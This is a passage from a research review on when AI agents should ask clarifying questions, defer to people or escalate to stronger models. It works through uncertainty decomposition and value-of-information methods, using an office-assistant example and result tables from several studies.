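Training data for these methods is expensive because each case needs the expert's decision as well as the right answer. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and colleagues suggest taking the right answer from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the expert's decision from another radiologist, so each image needs at least four readings. To reduce the expense, they suggest training less of the model, for example by fitting only a linear classifier and deferral rule on top of a pretrained network, which takes fewer cases. Other researchers avoid the expense by simulating the expert, as Mozannar and Sontag did in their chest X-ray tests. A simulated expert's strengths follow a pattern the researchers chose, so success with one is weak evidence that a method will work with real radiologists.

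Experts also differ from one another and change over time, while the theory treats the expert as a fixed function. A deferral rule fitted to one radiologist's record may send the wrong cases to a colleague. One remedy is to keep a separate record for each person and use the version of the theory for several experts. For hierarchies of models, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* recommends estimating the smaller model's chance of success separately and putting the costs and the larger model's reliability into the threshold. If the larger model changes, developers then recompute the threshold without retraining anything. But using a single reliability figure for each receiver makes the threshold fixed again, which repeats the mistake over cases A and B.

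Deferral changes the expert's workload too. Mozannar and colleagues' method lets developers cap the share of cases deferred, which protects a person's time, though less well if many agents share that person. The cap doesn't control the mix of cases. A radiologist who used to read every scan may now spend the day on the difficult ones, and their earlier record may overstate how well they will do. More representative data would have to come from people working under the deferral rule, so developers need a rule before they can collect it. It is sensible to treat the first rule as provisional and refit it on the decisions experts make under it.

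An alternative is to leave every case with the expert and show the model's answer as a second opinion. Mozannar and colleagues cite evidence that people then rely too much on the model when it is wrong, and that the expert and model together rarely do better than either alone.

### Deferring to a stronger model

A larger model is easier to study than a person because developers can run it on every training case. But most current agent systems don't consider the larger model's ability when deciding whether to defer to it.

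*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small model to use by default and a large one for difficult steps. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and then proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

The researchers compared three uncertainty scores computed from the action's token probabilities: the probability of the whole action, the average log-probability per token (which they call perplexity), and the average entropy at each token. On 2,411 recorded steps, which GPT-5.2 had labelled as sensible or not, the three scores had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.71. The same scores computed on the small model's written reasoning did worse, and so did semantic entropy, at 0.67. They set the threshold to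 produce about five calls to the large model per task, without estimating how harmful an error would be.

The tests covered 400 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and 200 runs of MiniGrid, where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The table gives the results for Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, with perplexity as the score.

| Who chose the actions | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
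|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | $9.22 | 85.5% |
| Large model on random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 | 93.0% |
| Large model on uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model only | 78.3% | $45.21 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the combination did about as well as GPT-5.2 alone for little more than a third of the cost, and made about 15% as many calls to it, but it fell short on MiniGrid. Calling the large model at random steps produced much of the improvement, about 70% on ALFWorld and nearly 80% on MiniGrid. Using the uncertainty score instead added 3.8 points on ALFWorld, though part of that could be chance, since the reported standard deviations were 1.1 and 2.6 points. Piatrashyn and colleagues found an advantage over random calls in every combination of models they tried, which makes a real but modest effect more likely.

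Other systems hand over the rest of the task instead of a single step. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tests this on OSWorld, a collection of computer desktop tasks. It compares the weak model's internal activations with those from its past runs to produce a score, which is high when they are closer to the failures than to the successes. If the score passes a threshold at the start or after any action, Claude Opus 5 finishes the task.

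With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the weak model, the agent handed 64% of tasks to Opus 5. Escalation alone brought success to 67.9% at $0.41 per task. That was better than the 61.7% reached by handing over the same share of tasks at random, but below the 72.9% Opus 5 reached by doing every task, at $0.51 each. The full system, which also checks Opus 5's actions after the handover, reached 73.7% for less than a cent more per task.

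Both systems estimate only how likely the weaker model is to fail, not whether the stronger one would succeed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that, for handovers at the start of a task, sending the riskiest tasks to the stronger model is best if the gain from escalating rises with the risk. They add that this condition may not hold when both models struggle with the same tasks.

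A programming test in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* shows how often that can happen. The junior model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 160 of 257 tasks, and the senior model, with 7 billion, solved 208. The senior solved 96% of the tasks the junior solved, but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the junior failed. A perfect predictor of the junior's failures would therefore escalate 97 tasks and gain nothing on 43 of them. The paper's threshold formula uses a single reliability figure for the senior. Using the senior's overall success rate of 81% would greatly overestimate its reliability on the tasks most likely to be escalated.

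In the same test, the system could escalate in the middle of an answer. It updated its estimate of success as the junior wrote, and abandoned the answer when the estimate fell below 0.5. It escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and reached 74.7% accuracy while generating slightly fewer tokens than the junior alone. Waiting for the junior to finish before deciding gave about the same accuracy as escalating mid-answer, but took 41% more tokens than the junior alone. These totals count tokens from both models equally, although the senior's cost more to produce, so escalating mid-answer may not save anything over using the junior alone. The estimate also predicted success less well early on, with an AUROC of 0.51 at the start of an answer and 0.76 at the end. The results come from a single run with one pair of models on one benchmark.

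To estimate the gain from escalating, developers need the stronger model's results on the same cases, which learning-to-defer losses also require. These results are easy to collect for short programming tasks, because both models can attempt every task. For an agent in the middle of a long task, developers would have to restore the environment to the moment of the decision and let each model continue from there.

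## Three reasons to defer: unclear instructions, missing knowledge and risky outcomes

The rules described so far compare the agent's chance of being right with a threshold or with someone else's chance of being right. They don't account for why the agent is unsure. The office assistant could have a confidence of 0.7 for three different reasons.

An instruction is unclear when it has more than one plausible reading. For example, a user says "cancel Friday's meeting with Sam" when there are two such meetings, and the assistant estimates a 0.7 probability that the user means the one at ten o'clock. The assistant should ask, because the user knows which meeting they meant.

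The agent may lack a fact or skill that is available elsewhere. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "cancel my ten o'clock with Sam and free up the room". The request is clear, but the assistant is only 70% confident that deleting a meeting also releases its room. The user has probably never thought about it, so the assistant should check the booking system's help page or pass the matter to the office manager.

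Finally, the outcome may be risky, meaning uncertain even to someone who understands the request and knows everything that can be known at the time. For example, a user says "cancel Friday's review if Sam won't be back for it". Sam is flying in that day, flights on that route arrive in time on 70% of days, and the six other attendees need an answer now. The agent can't get a better estimate than 70% by asking or searching. The people who would bear the consequences should choose between the risk of holding the review without Sam and the risk of delaying the project unnecessarily.

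With a threshold of 0.75, the assistant would defer in all three cases, but it would not know whom to defer to. With learning to defer, it can pick the user for the two meetings and the office manager for the room. For the flight, nobody is more likely to be right than the assistant, so it would act alone and keep the review. That may be the wrong choice, because cancelling has the lower expected loss if a wasted afternoon is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless delay. The assistant could calculate this, but only if somebody had told it how to weigh the two outcomes.

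A larger model can help with the room if it has the missing knowledge, but not with the two meetings. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that a model cannot resolve an ambiguous request without outside input, however capable it is. They therefore treat ambiguity, the harm of a wrong action and the user's effort as separate quantities when deciding whether a question is worth asking.

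### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty, such as that about the room, comes from what a model has not learned, so more or better training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that about the flight, comes from the data themselves and remains however good the model is. Researchers generally count ambiguity as aleatoric too, because no amount of training would reveal which meeting this user means.

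The standard way to measure the two is to train several models on the same task and split the entropy of their combined prediction:

H(y | x) = E_θ[H(y | x, θ)] + I(y; θ | x).

Here x is the input, y is the answer and θ is one model's parameters. The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the models' average prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, measures how much the models disagree. Researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty because models that had all learned the truth would agree.

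Suppose ten models predict whether deleting a meeting frees the room. If seven give a probability of 1 and three give 0, the average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Each model's own entropy is 0, so all 0.88 bits come from disagreement between the models. If all ten give a probability of 0.7, the average and its entropy are the same, but the models agree, so all 0.88 bits count as aleatoric uncertainty.

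An agent normally runs on one trained model, so there are no other models to compare it with and the last term is always zero. The formula therefore counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, whatever its cause. Sampling ten answers from the model doesn't help, because the samples only estimate the total uncertainty. Training several large language models would make it possible to measure their disagreement, but it would be prohibitively expensive.

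Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, simulated five models with ChatGPT alone by giving it five different sets of worked examples in its prompt. They tested this on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that people have marked as ambiguous or not. The average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.13 for both the ambiguous and the unambiguous questions. This measure detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

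Even with several models, the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may not be distinct in practice. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite tests of many methods in which the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. When two measures rank cases almost identically, an agent can't use them to decide whether to ask the user or search for a fact.

### Why ambiguity disappears when the user answers

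Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed input, and in a conversation the input changes. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "cancel Friday's meeting with Sam", and the assistant is 70% sure the user means the ten o'clock meeting. If it asks and the user replies "the ten o'clock", the reply becomes part of the input and removes the uncertainty without retraining the model.

One could argue that the uncertainty about the original words is as great as ever and that the longer conversation is simply a different input. Kirchhof and colleagues consider it equally defensible to say that the uncertainty was reducible all along, because the agent could have asked. They draw on a 2009 argument about engineering models by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who held that uncertainty is epistemic as long as the modeller intends to reduce it and becomes aleatoric when the modeller stops trying.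 The label then depends as much on what the modeller plans to do as on the problem itself.

An agent benefits more from identifying what would reduce its uncertainty. A two-word answer from the user can clear up the ambiguity about the two meetings, which training cannot do. A help page would reduce the agent's uncertainty about the room, but asking the user would not.

### Comparing answers to clarified requests

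Hou and colleagues turn the usual ensemble around. They keep one model and vary the input. A language model first writes several clarifications of the request, each of which settles on one reading. The main model then answers each clarified version, and the method splits the entropy of the combined answers:

H(y | x) = I(y; C | x) + E_C[H(y | x, C)],

where C is the clarification. The first term on the right measures how much the answer depends on the reading, and so estimates ambiguity. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the request is clear.

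For the two meetings, the clarifications would be "the ten o'clock" and "the three o'clock". Given either one, the assistant is certain which meeting to cancel, so the second term is 0 and all 0.88 bits count as ambiguity. For the room, any clarification leaves the prediction at 0.7 to 0.3, so the ambiguity is 0 and all 0.88 bits stay in the second term. The flight gives the same result. The assistant can therefore use the method to decide whether to ask the user, but not whether searching would help when the request is clear. Hou and colleagues interpret the second term as missing knowledge only under the assumption that all aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity, which is false for the flight.

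They tested the method with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous and clear instructions they built with ChatGPT. The table shows how well each measure separated ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Measure | AUROC on AmbigQA | AUROC on AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble over clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.72 | 0.81 |
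| Ensemble over the datasets' own clarifications | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The gap between the last two rows shows that the decomposition works much better when somebody supplies the right interpretations than when a model has to think of them. AmbigInst is easier because its ambiguities are explicit, whereas many of those in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. Real requests often contain the harder kind of ambiguity. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries behind AmbigQA, are ambiguous.

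If ambiguity is high, the agent can also offer the clarifications to the user as options, which makes the question quick to answer. The check takes extra computation, since Hou and colleagues sampled ten answers to estimate each distribution, but an agent could run it just once, when the request arrives.

### Telling missing knowledge from open questions

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of missing knowledge inside the model. A model that is unsure of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks a fact, because the text has essentially one right continuation. But even a perfect model would be unsure what follows "Vänern is", since many continuations are good.

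Ordinary text has no labels for this distinction, so the researchers used a larger model to create them. If the small model's prediction of the next token was uncertain and the large model's was nearly certain, they labelled the token knowable. If both predictions were uncertain, they labelled it unknowable. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. They chose tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow range, so that the amount of uncertainty would reveal little about the label.

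With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 65B as the large one, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 on Wikipedia text, compared with about 0.54 for the best threshold on the small model's entropy. The same probe, trained only on Wikipedia, scored 0.79 on code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on a question-and-answer forum. With Pythia, a family of smaller models, the score on code was only 0.67. These tests also left out the tokens on which the large model was moderately unsure. Including them lowered the LLaMA pair's accuracy from 85% to about 75% (guessing would give 50%).

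They also tried a test that needs no larger model. It puts one of the small model's candidate answers into the prompt, repeats the original text, and checks whether the model now copies the candidate. A model that lacks a fact should copy the suggestion, while one that has learned that many continuations are possible should not. The test gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on LLaMA models but only 0.53 to 0.54 on Pythia. The LLaMA result also fell almost to chance without a marker separating the two copies of the text, so an agent could not safely rely on this test.

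The probe may be more useful for deciding when to hand a step to a larger model, since neither ReDAct nor LEASH factors in how well the larger model would do. But it predicts the larger model's confidence, not its correctness, and Ahdritz and colleagues tested it on single tokens rather than actions.

Their labels also make "knowable" mean "known to the larger model". If the rule about meeting rooms appears only on the company's help page, neither model has seen it. Both are unsure, so the method would put the room in the same group as the flight and the two meetings. So neither this method nor Hou and colleagues' can identify a risky outcome directly. At best, the agent can infer that an outcome is risky after it looks for other readings and missing facts and finds none.

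### Separate estimates during a task

Both methods deal with single questions or single tokens. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has an agent write two numbers at every step, its confidence that the next action will make progress and its uncertainty about the request. A request uncertainty of 0 means that the request is fully specified, 0.5 means that the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The agent must ask if request uncertainty is 0.5 or more.

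Matsnev tested this with five models in two simulated environments, the online shop WebShop and the household tasks of ALFWorld. Half the tasks had details removed, and an agent that asked about one of these received the full version. The F1 score combines the share of an agent's questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. The table gives averages over the five models, calculated from Matsnev's results. The last row shows the score an agent would get by asking on every task.

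| Method | F1 on WebShop | F1 on ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence figure | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Separate figure for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Agents with a separate figure did much better than those with a single one, but on WebShop they still did worse than if they had always asked. F1 only lightly penalizes asking too often, so accuracy is a fairer test. The agents with two figures judged 68% of ALFWorld tasks correctly but only 49% of WebShop tasks, about the same as random guessing. GPT-5.1 asked on only about a tenth of the WebShop tasks with incomplete instructions.

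The comparison also doesn't show that separating the confidence figures caused the improvement. The single-figure prompt included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The two-figure prompt added a scale, a warning to check every open detail and a compulsory rule for asking. An agent with one figure might also have improved if given the same instructions about missing details.

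Models also use the scale differently. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking to 0.75, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp had its best ALFWorld F1, 0.88, while GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking and its F1 fell to 0.07. Average task success across all benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one figure to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the drop to the extra reasoning about the request, which leaves less reasoning for the task, though a difference this small could be chance.

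Training may work better than prompting. Matsnev reports that Suri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to ask for clarification, using a reward weighted by certainty. Its clarification accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%.

Uncertainty can also be divided by where it enters a task. Oh and colleagues express a task's total uncertainty as the uncertainty in the user's request plus, for each step, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in what the user or a tool returns. They observe that most existing methods measure only the uncertainty in the agent's actions. Lin and colleagues add that an agent cannot estimate the noise from tools and changing environments through introspection. However, knowing where the uncertainty enters is not enough to decide how to respond. If the assistant distrusts what the calendar returns, reloading the page helps if it is out of date, but not if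 a colleague is still deciding whether to attend.

### Whether to keep the two-way split

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the aleatoric-epistemic split doesn't suit agents that talk to people, partly because researchers don't agree on what the terms mean. For example, a model might conclude that deleting a meeting either always frees the room or never does, but have no idea which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but near its minimum if defined as the number of possibilities, because only two are left. A third definition, distance from the training data, can't be applied without knowing what the data were.

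Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that no amount of data will remove. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because no straight line can do better, while others call them epistemic because a curve could fit the data better.

They propose that researchers instead study underspecification, where the user has left out information or hasn't made the task clear. They also want agents to explain what they are unsure about and what would help, since the user can't learn either from a number alone. But they accept that numbers are better when another program receives them, such as one that applies a threshold.

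Kirchhof and colleagues also give reasons for keeping the old terms. The words are familiar and indicate roughly what a method is for. The distinction is still useful during training, especially for choosing which new examples to label, because labels are wasted on cases that more data can't settle. The researchers accept these reasons and ask only that anyone who uses the terms define them.

This leaves less disagreement than the paper's title suggests. The two-way split helps a developer decide whether to collect more training data, because it separates out the uncertainty that training can reduce. It is less useful to an agent in the middle of a task, which has a fixed model and needs to know whether to ask, search or let someone choose. The split puts the two meetings and the flight in the same class, even though they call for different responses.

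### Mixed cases

The borders are also unclear when we divide uncertainty by what would resolve it. Suppose the assistant asks "the ten o'clock or the three o'clock?" and the user replies "I don't mind, I just need a free hour". The request looked ambiguous, but the user had no preference to discover, so asking again would be useless. The assistant can instead use what it knows about the meetings to help the user form a preference. It can point out that the catch-up involves only Sam while the review involves six other people, and recommend cancelling the catch-up.

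Kirchhof and colleagues note that the user may not have the missing information either. If the request is "cancel the meeting that Sam wanted to move", the assistant again has two candidates, and a method that compares readings would report ambiguity. But the user may have forgotten which one Sam meant. Sam would know, and may have said so in an email, so the assistant should search the mail and then ask Sam.

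Missing knowledge can also hide ambiguity. Before the assistant opens the calendar, "Friday's meeting with Sam" seems to have one meaning, and the assistant's confidence may be 0.99. It finds the second meeting only when it searches the calendar. This is a reason to look things up before asking when the search is easy and harmless, and to estimate ambiguity again afterwards.

Risk can turn into missing knowledge as time passes. Nobody knows on Wednesday whether Sam's flight will be late, but the airline may know on Friday morning. If the other six people can wait until then, the assistant should suggest postponing the decision. If they can't, it should give the user the 70% figure and the consequences of each choice. Asking only "should I cancel?" would leave the user to find the odds, which the assistant already has.

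## What a question is worth

Even when the office assistant knows who could settle a doubt, it still has to decide whether to ask. Suppose again that the user says "cancel Friday's meeting with Sam", and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 to the ten o'clock meeting and 0.3 to the three o'clock. Cancelling the right meeting is worth 10 to the user and cancelling the wrong one is worth −20. If the assistant cancels the ten o'clock now, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it asks first and the user answers correctly, it cancels the right meeting and the value is 10. The answer therefore adds 9, so the assistant should ask unless the interruption's harm to the user is greater than 9.

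Now suppose the assistant can undo a wrong cancellation with a loss of 1, so a mistake still leaves an outcome worth 9. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7, and an answer would raise that to 10, a gain of only 0.3. If asking reduces the value by 1, the assistant should ask in the first case and act in the second. Its uncertainty is 0.88 bits in both cases, so a rule based only on uncertainty would treat them alike.

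### The rule

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer rather than before it. Dong and colleagues, who apply the idea to language-model agents, trace it to the decision theory of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966). Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to each reading θ of the request, and U(θ, a) the value of action a if that reading is right. Without asking, the best the agent can expect is

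V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

A question q has several possible answers. After each answer y, the agent would have new probabilities b_y and might choose a different action. The value of the question is the average over the answers, minus what the agent could expect anyway:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).

The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each question it could ask. It then asks the question with the highest result, if that result is positive. Otherwise it acts without asking.

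When the answer is sure to be right, this calculation gives the same decisions as a confidence threshold. In the first case, the right and wrong actions differ in value by 30, so at a confidence of 0.7 the answer adds 30 × 0.3 = 9. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the question is worth asking whenever confidence is below 1 − 1/30, or about 0.97. In the reversible case, the difference is only 1, so the question is never worth asking.

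The assistant needs the fuller rule when answers are unreliable. If the user remembers the right meeting only 90% of the time, following the answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the question adds 6 instead of 9. If the assistant is already 95% sure of the ten o'clock, asking this user adds nothing. Even if the user says "the three o'clock", the probability of the ten o'clock falls only to 0.68, and cancelling it is still the best action, so the assistant would do the same thing after either answer.

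According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation, or the value of its later actions. Authorisation matters because "yes, go ahead" can permit an action that was off limits before, even if the agent learns nothing new about what the user wants.

Apart from the burden of asking, getting an answer cannot make the agent worse off on average, because the agent could always ignore the answer and act as it would have without it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof, which requires that the agent update its probabilities correctly and that the same actions be available after the answer as before. The second condition fails if somebody else books the only free room while the agent waits for a reply.

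### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues use a language model to supply most of the numbers. At each turn, their method goes through five steps:

1. The model gives a probability to each candidate on a list of things the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question and each candidate, it predicts how the user would reply. This gives the probability of each answer.
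4. It receives the conversation again with an imagined answer added, and estimates the probabilities afresh.
5. A program computes the expected gain from each question, subtracts the cost, and asks the best one if the result is positive.

The researchers tested this on four tasks. In two guessing games, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for a reward of 1, or one of 15 diseases from a patient's messages, for a reward of 10. In the third task, it predicted which of three flights a user would prefer after seeing five of their earlier choices. The fourth was shopping on WebShop, again with details removed from the requests. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 at two different penalties per question. The guessing game scores are equivalent to the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

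| Method | Guessing games, 0.01 | Guessing games, 0.05 | Flights, 0.01 | Flights, 0.05 | WebShop, 0.01 | WebShop, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Let the model judge when to stop | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
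| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The value-of-information agent is at or near the top of every column without any tuning, whereas the fixed numbers and thresholds in the table are the best of several that the researchers tried for each task and penalty per question. It has a clear lead on the flights task but none on WebShop, where questions were not worth asking at the higher penalties.

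One pair of games shows how the value-of-information agent takes the stakes into account. In the animal-guessing game, it stopped after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident, because another question wouldn't have helped enough to justify asking it. In the medical diagnosis game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. An agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have given that wrong diagnosis. The value-of-information agent asked four more questions and correctly settled on constipation. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

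In REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means instead of working from a list of candidates. It scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities. The model then drafts a response and rates it against each guess. The average of these ratings, weighted by the probabilities, is the value of acting now. To value a question, the model predicts how a user with each of the five intentions would reply. It then revises its guesses, drafts a new response and rates it.

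REVOIR also allows for users who correct mistakes. If the user can reject a response and explain what was wrong with it, acting is another way to get information. REVOIR then multiplies the expected value of a second attempt by the probability of a correction and adds the result to the value of acting. It assumes that the probability of a correction is one minus the probability of the leading guess. For the two meetings, the probability of a correction would be 0.3.

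The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions listed with their possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played the user and graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. ReAct is a common way of running agents in which the model reasons in writing before each action and decides whether to ask. The word budget is the longest message that REVOIR doesn't penalize for length.

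| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections, if the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
| Majority of 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.56 | 7.2 | 0.55 |
| REVOIR, valuing only reduced uncertainty, small word budget | 2.0 | 0.53 | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
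| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |

With this model, REVOIR mainly reduces the number of questions asked. Its answers are about as good as ReAct's, and with a small word budget it asks half as many questions. The scoring scale is narrower than it looks, because a model that paraphrased the reference answer scored only 0.62. When users could correct mistakes, REVOIR with the large budget cut its questions from 5.6 to 2.6 and relied on corrections instead, while ReAct asked more questions than before.

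Real users might reject fewer answers than the simulated one. Nine human annotators read a sample of the conversations, and their verdicts matched the simulated user's on 72 of 89 answers. But the annotators agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. REVOIR still performed well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of the questions with replies such as "just go with your best guess", although REVOIR's model of the user did not include such replies.

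Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it asked no questions. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film, and the grader did not penalise the extra names. Covering every interpretation is a sensible way to answer a question, but it rarely works for actions, since the office assistant, for example, can't cancel both meetings to be safe.

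A second test used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where the agent cooks for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B and profiles of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An agent fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the profiles, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR asked less almost entirely because it recognised questions that would not improve the meal.

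Both methods evaluate only the next question, so they can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose the assistant could move the review to Monday, but only if Sam and the room are both free, and each has an even chance of being free. Moving it is worth 10 if both are free and −20 if not, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Learning that Sam is free raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%, which is still too low to justify moving the review. Asking about Sam is therefore worth nothing by itself, and a one-step agent won't do it. But asking about Sam, and then about the room if Sam is free, gains 2.5 on average. If each question subtracts 1, the plan's average of 1.5 questions leaves a net gain of 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has this limitation and leave longer plans to future work.

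### When the numbers are wrong

As with a plain threshold, overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence when mistakes are serious. Wrong values can do as much harm as wrong probabilities. Suppose the assistant correctly gives the ten o'clock a probability of 0.7 but wrongly assumes that it can undo the cancellation at a loss of 1, even though the notices have gone out and people have made other plans. It calculates that an answer would add only 0.3 and that it would lose 1 by asking, so it skips the question and ends up with an expected value of 1 instead of 9.

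An interpretation the assistant has not considered is harder to guard against. If the user means a different Sam and neither of the two meetings is the right one, an assistant that has split all its probability between them will assign no value to finding that out.

Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated for animals and less so for diseases. They argue that the method works well anyway, but in their tests it did poorly when the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, the method beat the best alternative at penalties of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 per question, by up to 1.36 points. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for the best confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With correct estimates, an agent that asks only when it expects to gain would not do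 worse on average than one that never asks, so the model must have overestimated how much the answers would help. Part of the reason may be that the agent picks the highest of several rough estimates, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

The values are no easier to obtain than the probabilities. Dong and colleagues chose the rewards themselves. In the CondAmbigQA tests, REVOIR used the same language model to write the responses, guess what the user wanted and rate the responses against those guesses, so a misunderstanding could affect all three steps. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem with a benchmark, Ask2Decide, that turns each decision into a mathematical optimisation problem and withholds some of the facts. A solver can then calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and how good the agent's final decision is. This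 is a better test of whether an agent asks the right questions than the opinion of human annotators, but it works only for decisions that somebody can write as optimisation problems.

The penalty for interrupting a user is perhaps the least certain number of all. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question, although a tenth question probably annoys people more than a first. They also note that questions may press users for private information such as symptoms. REVOIR lets users say how many words they are willing to read and write. Messages within that limit carry no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 for a message of twice the length. Neither method accounts for what the user is doing when the question arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human-computer interaction which found that the effect of an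 interruption depends on its timing and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one.

### When to ask during a long task

The rule compares asking now with acting now, but an agent on a long task can also ask later. If it waits, it may find the answer by itself. It may also do a lot of work on a wrong assumption. Gulati and colleagues express the second risk as a limit on what a late answer can be worth:

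VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing information. If an agent has spent half its actions building a report in the wrong format, an answer about the format can recover at most half of its original value. They expected the goal of a task to affect nearly everything the agent does from the start, and the source of its data to matter only at some steps.

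To test this, they took 84 tasks, each missing a piece of information, and supplied it partway through in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents could not ask for it. The researchers measured how many actions each model needed with full instructions, and sent the message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. They used the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), SWE-Bench Pro (programming tasks) and TheAgentCompany (a simulated office). The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task attempted by one model.

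| Missing information | Cases | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Goal, TheAgentCompany | 65 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
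| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
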